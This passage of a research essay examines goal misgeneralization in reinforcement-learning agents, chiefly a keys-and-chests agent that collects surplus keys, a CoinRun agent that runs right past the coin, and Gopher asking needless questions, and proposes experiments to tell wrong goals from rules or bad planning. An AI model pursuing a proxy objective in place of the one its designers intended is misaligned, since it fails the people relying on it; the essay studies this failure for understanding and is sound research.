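| 40 | Takes a surplus key | 4 | 1 |
| 76 | Walks back to square 4 and opens the last chest | 3 | 0 |

The agent collects all six keys before it opens the last chest, as the original agent routinely did. It opens two chests before that, but only because they are in its path. A better player would go back to square 4 with its first key and open the last chest at step 40. The agent's discounted return is about 2.88, compared with 2.92 for the better player. With a time limit of 60 steps, the agent would open two chests and the better player three.

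The rule works well in the training levels. Where several keys lie close together, the agent would take them all before opening a chest, which usually wastes little time. Given enough time, it would still use every key, since these levels have more chests than keys. Training would therefore have done little to change the rule.

Given enough time, the agent also opens every chest in the test corridor, so the rule alone does not explain a large drop in return. It would explain one if the agent went to a chest only when the chest was within 10 steps. This limit makes no difference in the training corridor, where the agent never has to walk more than 4 squares from a key to a chest. In the test corridor, the agent ends up on square 40 with four keys, 36 squares from the only closed chest, and the rule no longer covers its situation. The network would still produce some move, but the agent might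 never reach the chest.

This is an advantage over the other two readings, in which a capable agent that cares about chests should walk the 36 squares. But it is also a weakness, because we can add or remove such limits until the rule fits almost any result, much as we can adjust the value of a key in the mixed version of the terminal reading.

### Chasing the icons

The agent sometimes tries to collect the key icons in its own inventory, which looks like an attraction to key-shaped pixels. The heuristic reading easily explains this, since an agent that responds to the sight of a key can also respond to the sight of a key icon.

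The other readings can also explain why the agent pursued the icons, if the network mistook them for keys in the maze. An agent that wanted keys for their own sake would go after the icons, and so would one that planned to gather every key first. The episodes therefore suggest that the network did not always distinguish icons from keys, but they don't indicate why it pursued keys.

They do count against some sophisticated versions of these readings. An agent that wanted to have keys and understood its inventory would know it already had these keys. An agent that matched the keys in hand to the closed chests would also have to read the icons correctly. But a planner that only wanted to clear the maze of keys first would not need to understand the icons.

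It also matters that the agent hardly ever had a full inventory in training. In the corridors, it never held more than one key in training but held up to four in the test. Training probably did discourage chasing a single icon, since an agent stuck that way would leave its key unused and lose a reward, but this may not have carried over to a display with four or five icons. After the last key, a many-keys level may also have had no chest nearby to draw the agent away from the corner. If this is right, the agent should have got stuck more often when it held more keys, but Langosco and colleagues do not report how many it held when it got stuck.

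Brown and Young offer a more precise account of such attractions. They model an agent's preferences with ten numbers, one for each color or shape, although the network has 4.8 million parameters. In their model, training an agent to reach one object also makes it more inclined to pursue similar objects, where similarity depends on how the network responds to their features. If this held for the keys-and-chests agent, it would be drawn from the start to an icon that closely resembled a key, and would have to learn to ignore it during training. Their mazes had no inventory, so they did not test this case.

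The icons cannot fully explain hoarding, since the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained carried too many keys even when there were no icons to chase.

### Through the end wall in CoinRun

An experiment on the CoinRun agent shows that a policy can diverge from what the critic in the same network rates highly. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable and watched what the agent did when it got there.

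The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had been steering by the critic's estimate, it would have stayed to the left of the wall or come back.

So the critic's estimate was a poor guide to the policy. In keys and chests too, the agent might have fetched surplus keys because of a separate habit in the policy, even if the critic overrated them. But the result does not show that the CoinRun agent lacked a goal. Langosco and colleagues describe "move right" as the policy's own proxy objective, different from the critic's.

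Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later compared a trained agent in *CoinRun* with a player that followed a fixed rule, choosing randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right, whatever was on the screen. The fixed-rule player got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels with randomly placed coins, while the trained agent got it in 59.13 percent. Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting their company's training method, suggest that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards and getting stuck.

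Shah and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different network and training method: their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. These results support the idea that the agents mostly ran into the coin by accident. But a similar number of coins does not mean that the trained agent worked like the fixed rule, because the agent, unlike the fixed player, could respond to obstacles.

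Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent's internal state represented the coin. They trained two controllers on the test levels to decide, at each step, whether the agent or an expert should choose the move. The controller that saw the game screen gave control to the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's internal features did so 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It tended to give control to the expert near ledges instead.

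Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin, because training had not made the coin relevant. The evidence is indirect, since many of the coins were on ledges and the controller could do well without detecting them. But the same argument applies to some extent to keys and chests. The network had to detect both kinds of object to earn reward, but it never had to work out whether the agent already held enough keys, so it may never have learned to.

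### A preference that came down to a color channel

In the 2022 version of their color-and-shape experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggested that color guided its choices more than shape did.

*Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* traces much of this preference to how the agent's images were encoded. The network receives a color image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line through either one. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green grid. An agent that relied on green would therefore go to the yellow gem, as if it preferred yellow.

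However, many agents chose a green line over a yellow gem. They now seemed to prefer shape, although only the line's color had changed. On black backgrounds, agents that differed only in their random seeds split about evenly between a red line and a green line. An agent's choice between those two lines explained about 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the color channel was an important part of the explanation but not all of it.

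The keys-and-chests agent may likewise have responded to some feature of keys, such as a color or an outline, that the icons shared. That would not by itself favor the heuristic reading, because an agent can pursue a goal defined by a feature that its designers did not expect. The color study does show that a natural description of an agent's preference can be wrong about what the agent responds to.

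Shrinking the original maze picture to 64 by 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The keys-and-chests agent saw pictures of the same size. If chests disappeared more often than keys, the agent could have neglected them because it did not see them. Langosco and colleagues do not report whether chests disappeared more often.

Brown and Young found a preference for shape in their mazes, the opposite of the original result. But they trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their study cannot show how much an agent's preferences depended on the seed.

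### Shields after the monsters are gone

The closest parallel to surplus keys is a game that Shah and colleagues built. An agent moves around a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the encounter destroys both the shield and the monster, so shields are useful only while monsters remain.

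Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. Monsters were almost always around in the first 25 steps, so the agents trained on short episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the test, these agents kept gathering shields after they had destroyed the monsters, and they collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps.

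The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. Unlike the agents trained on 25 steps, they had often kept playing after the monsters were gone and had learned to focus on apples.

Shah and colleagues gave the agents the number of shields they held as a separate input, so shield icons could not have confused them. The result still fits all three readings, since the agents trained on 25 steps might have valued shields for their own sake, expected more monsters, or followed a rule that worked while monsters were around. They did not follow a rule of always preferring shields to apples, though. Shah and colleagues place their behavior between that rule and preferring shields only when there are monsters, so the agents had learned to respond to the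 absence of monsters to some extent.

Another of their examples makes a rule seem more natural. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked what 6 was. Asking questions had been necessary in every example, just as fetching keys had been useful in every training maze. Shah and colleagues describe the model's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. But it seems at least as natural to say that the model had picked up a routine from the examples as to say that it wanted to know the value of 6.

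### Is a flexible rule already a goal?

One objection is that the rule amounts to a goal. The corridors make going to the nearest key look simpler than it is. In a real maze, the agent has to find a way around walls it has never seen, from wherever it is. If it can do this in maze after maze, it is hard to deny that it is seeking keys. Langosco and colleagues contrast pursuing a reward with following a fixed set of reactions, but a rich enough set of reactions may look just like pursuit.

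Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue more generally, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether researchers look at behavior or inside the network. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger, and its behavior so far may fit all of these. Similarly, the keys-and-chests agent might be after keys, keys still in the maze, or anything that looks like a key.

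Much of this is right, and a defender of the heuristic reading can accept that the agent seeks each key it goes to. The disagreement is about whether the agent chooses its moves because of where they lead or because of what it sees. Even if goal-directedness has no objective measure in general, these two descriptions can predict different moves in a particular maze.

For example, we could put a key in a sealed cell close to the agent and leave other keys within reach farther away. An agent that sought to collect keys, and could see which routes were open, would ignore the sealed key and take the others. An agent that moved toward the closest key on the screen would get stuck against the wall of the cell. The inventory icons were an accidental version of this test, and the agent sometimes failed it. But a failure would not distinguish between the two kinds of agent, because one that wanted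 keys might also misjudge which ones it could reach.

Looking inside the network could help. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels that track the position of the cheese in a network trained to find it. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network behaved as if the cheese were there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also argues for looking inside. It found that a language model's moves in a grid world broadly matched its rough internal map of where it and the goal were.

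Finding channels that track keys would not be enough to distinguish the readings, because an agent that follows the rule also needs to know where the keys are. The test described for the planning reading, editing what the network predicts will follow from fetching a key, would be more useful. If that edit made the agent leave a visible key alone, a simple reaction to the sight of keys could not fully explain its behavior. Failing to find any such prediction would favor the heuristic reading, but only weakly, because the network might represent the prediction in a form the researchers did not look for.

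## Whether definitions or further experiments can decide

All three readings predict that the agent will fetch surplus keys, so seeing it fetch more will not distinguish them. A stricter definition of goal-seeking might distinguish them using the behavior already recorded. Otherwise, researchers have to test the agent in mazes where the readings predict different behavior.

### Agents and devices

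The strictest available definition builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. *Agents and Devices* describes any system as either a device or an agent. A device follows a fixed rule that turns what it senses into what it does, such as "turn right when there is a wall in front". An agent has a goal and mostly makes the moves that best achieve it. The calculation compares how well the two descriptions predict the system's moves.

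A falling stone is a device, because its curved path can be predicted from physics but not from a wish to reach the ground. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is closer to an agent because, although it only reacts to the board, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

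Langosco and colleagues use this idea to define goal misgeneralization formally. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy saw and did. For each candidate reward function R, p(τ | R) is the probability that a policy pursuing R would produce τ, and η(R) is the weight that R had beforehand. The same goes for each fixed rule d. The two descriptions then predict the trajectory with probabilities

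p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). To infer which reward it seems to pursue, the researcher updates the weights:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 by 20 grid in which a player walks to a goal square. They generated four kinds of path instead of training an agent. A player with the wrong goal takes the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. A player that has lost its capability has memorized a single path but starts somewhere else, so it moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to hit that path. In the table, a smaller number means a better prediction.

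| Kind of path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that the player is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Right goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the path is about 8 million times more likely under the agent description than under the device description. So the test distinguishes a player that walks purposefully to the wrong place from one that is lost.

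Langosco and colleagues computed these figures only for the grid, not for keys and chests. They acknowledge that useful prior weights for objectives are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

### What the test would make of keys and chests

A small example shows what the calculation could achieve. The agent is in a corridor with one key. The only closed chest is five steps to the left, and a surplus key is five steps to the right. Suppose that, whatever guides the agent, it makes the recommended move with probability 0.9 and the opposite move with probability 0.1. The agent walks to the key.

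| Explanation | Probability of the five steps | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent chest-seeker | 0.00001 | 25% | 0.0006% |
| Terminal reading, keys only | 0.59 | 25% | 33.3% |
| Planning reading, all keys first | 0.59 | 25% | 33.3% |
| Heuristic reading, nearest key first | 0.59 | 25% | 33.3% |

One short walk makes the hypothesis that the agent is a competent chest-seeker about 59,000 times less likely than each of the other three. Those three predicted the walk equally well, so their weights stay equal, and more walks like it would not change that.

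The formal test could favor one of the three explanations, but only because of how the researcher sets it up. The calculation assumes that a goal-seeking player knows how the grid works. An agent that wanted to open chests but expected every key to open one would therefore count as a poor chest-seeker and a good key-seeker. The researcher would conclude that it was pursuing keys without having tested whether it wanted chests and planned badly.

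The general version of the method avoids this, because Orseau and colleagues let the agent have an imperfect model of its environment. A researcher could then add the candidate "wants chests, expects every key to open one". But an agent that fit this description would make nearly the same moves as one that fit "wants keys and chests, understands the game", so the outcome would depend on which candidate the researcher thought more plausible at the start.

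The heuristic reading depends just as much on the list of devices. The devices that Orseau and colleagues used sense only their own last move and the kind of square in front of them. They can't cross a maze to the nearest key, so an agent that followed the nearest-key rule would probably be classified as a goal-seeker. If the list included devices that see the whole screen and head for the nearest key, one of them would predict the agent's moves as well as any goal-based explanation could.

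The result also depends on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues classify a wall-following triangle as a device by a wide margin, 20.09 against 45.55 on the scale used above, but the only goals on their list were four colored balloons. If the list had included avoiding walls, which one could say the triangle wants, the margin might have been much smaller. "Go to the nearest key" and "collect keys" are about as close as the two descriptions of the thermostat.

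In a fifth description, the agent's goal changes along the way. Orseau and colleagues recorded a path that leads toward one balloon and then turns toward another. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49. Allowing the goal to switch improved the agent description's score to 30.30. An agent that wants keys for a while and then wants chests would fit the keys-and-chests behavior well, although Langosco and colleagues left switching out of their version.

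*Discovering agents* reserves the term "agent" for systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A thermostat does not qualify, because it would keep turning the heater on even if the heater cooled the room. Most trained policies would change only if someone retrained them, so the paper counts the training process as an agent. By this definition, the trained keys-and-chests policy is not an agent under any of the three readings.

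### A wrong goal or a missing capability?

Langosco and colleagues informally associate capabilities with understanding how the environment works, and goals with understanding what earns reward. By that distinction, the planning reading describes a capability failure, because the agent knows that only opening chests earns reward but doesn't understand that, in this environment, extra keys open nothing once it has enough for every chest. The terminal reading describes a goal failure, because the agent understands how the environment works but not what earns reward. The heuristic reading fits neither category well, because an agent can follow a rule that reacts to keys without understanding the environment or the reward.

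The formal definition requires only that the policy act purposefully and earn little reward, and an agent that plans badly can do both. That agent would count as a case of goal misgeneralization under the formal definition but as a capability failure under the gloss.

The verdict also depends on how the task is described. If the task is to open chests, the agent has the skills for it, because it finds its way through new mazes, picks up keys and opens chests with them. Its needless detours then look like a sign of some other goal. If the task is to gather what is needed and open the chests, it includes working out how many keys are enough, which the agent may be unable to do. If the task is to open every chest before time runs out, an agent that finishes slowly but within the limit has not failed.

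Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little further training, compared with the training needed from scratch. One could test the original agent this way by training it briefly on many-keys levels and measuring how long the hoarding lasts. The 2025 experiments do not provide this test, because any many-keys levels were included from the start of training.

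Such an experiment would measure how easily the fault can be corrected, but it would not identify the fault. A planner with a single false belief might improve as quickly as an agent with a misplaced desire, and Shah and colleagues would then say that both had the capability but pursued the wrong goal.

This helps explain why Rohin Shah singled out CoinRun as the clearer case. In the same comment, a draft newsletter summary, he wrote only that the keys-and-chests agent collects too many keys once they become common, without saying what its goal was.

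Anyone who mainly wants to prevent the failure does not need to classify it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for policies that can see the whole level, low worst-case regret is both necessary and sufficient for doing well in every mix of levels. This condition depends only on returns, so it is the same whether the agent wants keys, plans badly or follows a rule.

### Barnett's two players

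Barnett's 2019 proposal already included a way to interpret the result. He suggested hand-coding two players, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, each as efficiently as possible, and comparing the trained agent with both. He wrote that if the agent resembled the key collector more, one could be confident that it had picked up the wrong objective.

The test corridor used earlier to illustrate the heuristic reading has chests on squares 4, 18 and 32 and keys on squares 8, 12, 22, 26, 36 and 40. Each player starts on square 0.

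| Player | Steps at which chests open | Keys taken by step 40 | After step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chest opener | 12, 26, 40 | 4 | Has finished |
| Key collector | 18, 32 | 6 | Has nothing left to do |
| All keys first, then chests | 18, 32, 76 | 6 | Walks back to the last chest |
| Any key within 10 steps, otherwise a chest | 18, 32, 76 | 6 | Walks back to the last chest |

The best chest opener first differs from the other three agents at step 8, when it turns back with its first key. The key collector, the bad planner and the rule-follower make the same moves for 40 steps. The key collector even opens two chests, because they lie in its path and it is carrying keys. Comparing the agents with Barnett's two players would therefore group the bad planner and the rule-follower with the key collector, unless the comparison included what they did after taking the last key.

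The comparison would still be worth making because it would supply the missing baseline for chests that open by accident and show how much of the lost return an efficient key collector would also have lost. The third and fourth players could be added to the other two with little extra work.

### Two mazes that would separate the readings

Two tests would be informative. In test (a), the maze contains keys but no chests. In test (b), the agent starts with keys in hand and the maze contains chests but no more keys, since the players differ only once no keys are left to collect.

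| Explanation | (a) Keys but no chests | (b) Keys in hand, only chests in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reading, keys only | Collects the keys | Has no reason to open chests |
| Planning reading | Has no reason to collect keys | Opens the chests |
| Heuristic reading | Collects the keys | Opens the chests |
| Terminal reading, keys and chests both valued | Collects the keys | Opens the chests |

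Test (a) separates the planning reading from the others, and test (b) does the same for the keys-only version of the terminal reading. The last two rows are the same, so neither test can distinguish a rule from a goal that includes both objects.

Part of test (b) happens in ordinary play. Once the agent picks up the last key in a many-chests level, it has keys in hand, no loose keys left and plenty of chests. It earned high returns in such levels, so it must usually have gone on to open a chest. The informative version gives the agent more keys than there are closed chests, say four keys and one chest, a situation that never occurred in training.

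The original agent also reached that situation whenever it had taken every key in a many-keys level and still had a chest to open. Counting how often it then went to the chest would answer adamShimi's question.

An agent that leaves the chest shut may not want it, may be unable to find a distant one, or may be distracted by the row of icons. Running the same maze with one key in hand instead of four would help distinguish these causes. If the agent opens the chest with one key but not with four, it is probably reacting to the icons. If it finds a nearby chest but not a distant one, it has trouble searching.

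Test (a) uses a maze without chests, which is unlike anything in training, so odd behavior there might mean little. A less drastic version would keep the chests in view but seal them behind walls. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests, and could see that no path led to the chests, should then leave the keys alone.

Either version needs a random player for comparison. *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning* reports that in a simplified maze, even a player that moved at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out. It needed 96 steps on average, while a trained agent needed 4. Researchers would therefore learn little about the agent's goal from the number of keys it collected unless they also recorded how directly it went to them.

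### How far will the agent go for a key?

Researchers could distinguish between the last two rows of the table by measuring how much the agent values a key relative to a chest. They could put the agent in a corridor with one key in hand, a surplus key *a* steps to the left and the only closed chest *b* steps to the right, and let the episode continue after the chest opens. Suppose the agent values a chest at 1 and a key at *w*.

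If it takes the key first, it reaches the chest 2a steps later than it otherwise would. If it opens the chest first, it reaches the key 2b steps later. With a discount factor of 0.999, each step of delay costs about 0.1 percent of whatever the agent is waiting for. Taking the key first is therefore better when 2a is less than 2b × w, or

a < w × b.

The distance to the chest affects how far the agent will go for a key first, but it would have no effect under a rule such as "take any key within 10 steps".

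| Explanation | Farthest key taken first, chest 10 steps away | Farthest key taken first, chest 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| A key is worth half a chest | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| A key is worth one chest | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| A key is worth two chests | 20 steps | 40 steps |
| Rule: take any key within 10 steps | 10 steps | 10 steps |
| Plan: take all keys, then open chests | Any distance | Any distance |

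This test can eliminate particular rules, but not rules in general. "Go to whatever is nearest" gives the same results as valuing a key as much as a chest. To make the same choices as an agent that values keys, in every layout, a rule has to weigh the distance to one object against the distance to the other. The more layouts in which its choices match, the less the rule differs from a goal.

The agent's choices may also be noisy. Suppose a key is worth as much as a chest, and the key is 5 steps away while the chest is 20. Taking them in the wrong order reduces the agent's return by only about 1.5 percent, and training may never have taught it to avoid so small a loss. The researchers would therefore need many mazes for each pair of distances.

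Brown and Young provide a model for this. They ran each agent in 100 mazes for every pair of objects and fitted the objects' scores, s, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If the keys-and-chests agent went to the key in 73 mazes out of 100 and to the chest in 27, the key's score would be about 1 higher than the chest's. Repeating the test at several distances would show whether the preference changes with distance in the way we would expect if the agent were pursuing a goal.

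A further experiment would need more than one trained agent, because preferences in the color-and-shape experiments could change with the random seed alone. Training many agents need not take long, since the researchers cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor by simplifying the maze.

### Hidden icons and the count of surplus keys

Another experiment would be to cover the inventory display in the corner of the screen. This would stop the agent from chasing the icons there, but it would also make an agent with four keys look as if it had none. If the agent's route stayed the same, it was not using the display to decide when it had enough keys. If it started to walk past chests, it had been using the icons to judge when a chest was worth visiting.

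Researchers might learn more from the opposite change, which is to paint key icons in the corner while the agent holds no keys. If the maze has three closed chests and the corner shows three painted icons, an agent that compares the two numbers should stop collecting keys and go to the chests, which would not open. An agent that heads for any nearby key would keep collecting them.

Researchers could also look for the comparison inside the network by training a probe to detect whether the agent holds at least as many keys as there are closed chests. The examples would have to come from many-keys levels, because in training the agent always held fewer keys than there were closed chests.

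A probe might succeed even if the network never compares the icons with the chests, because both are in the picture and the probe could make the comparison itself. A further check would be to make the network represent a useful key as surplus, with an edit like those Bush and colleagues made. If the agent then ignored the key, the network would be using the comparison.

If the network correctly represented the surplus of keys and the agent still fetched the key, that would rule out the explanation that it believed every key opens a chest. By Langosco and colleagues' account, the failure would then be one of goals. Finding that the network does not track the surplus would settle less, because the agent could be a bad planner, a rule-follower, or an agent that values every key equally and has no use for the information.

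### What researchers have run since

The closest experiment so far uses the standard game of Heist, in which the agent has to take a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, before it can reach the gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a test of a trained agent in a cross-shaped maze, with the gem and the three keys in separate arms. The maze had no locks, so the agent didn't need the keys to reach the gem, but it still went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

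This resembles test (a), since the agent fetched a key when there was nothing to unlock. But the gem was still there, so the agent may have planned badly, wanting the gem and wrongly treating the key as a necessary step. It may instead have valued blue keys or followed a fixed order.

The same study offers some evidence for a fixed order. Raising all the activity in one layer of the network by a constant made the agent go to the green key first 94 percent of the time. Strongly negative activity seemed to mark the places the agent still had to visit, and it faded as the agent collected each object. Raising the activity may therefore have had the same effect as collecting an object, so the agent moved on to the next one. A general desire for keys would not explain why blue came before green.

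However, a fixed order could be a plan or a habit, and Heist forces the agent to follow the order in training, unlike the keys-and-chests experiment. According to the study, such a change may also work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Most of the study's results come from one saved version of one small network.

Two other investigations tried to redirect trained agents toward new goals. *Searching for Goals* concludes that its agent had goal-dependent reflexes, which the researchers could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that they could redirect in the same way. If the keys-and-chests agent were like this, it would fall between the readings, because it would represent a target but not plan beyond it.

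*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports little success in using probes to find instrumental goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It reports more success with retraining only a few of the network's weights, which showed that small groups of weights determined which rewards the agent pursued. Applied to the keys-and-chests agent, this method might show whether researchers can remove the pursuit of surplus keys without impairing the agent's ability to find and open chests.

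As of December 2026, there appear to be no published results from either of the two mazes for an agent trained on keys and chests. The same is true of the exchange-rate test, the covered or painted icons, the probe for surplus keys and Barnett's comparison with hand-coded players. The closest thing to a test with hidden icons is the work on the 2025 agents, whose inventory looked nothing like the keys in the maze. The code for the original experiment is public, so other researchers could run these tests.
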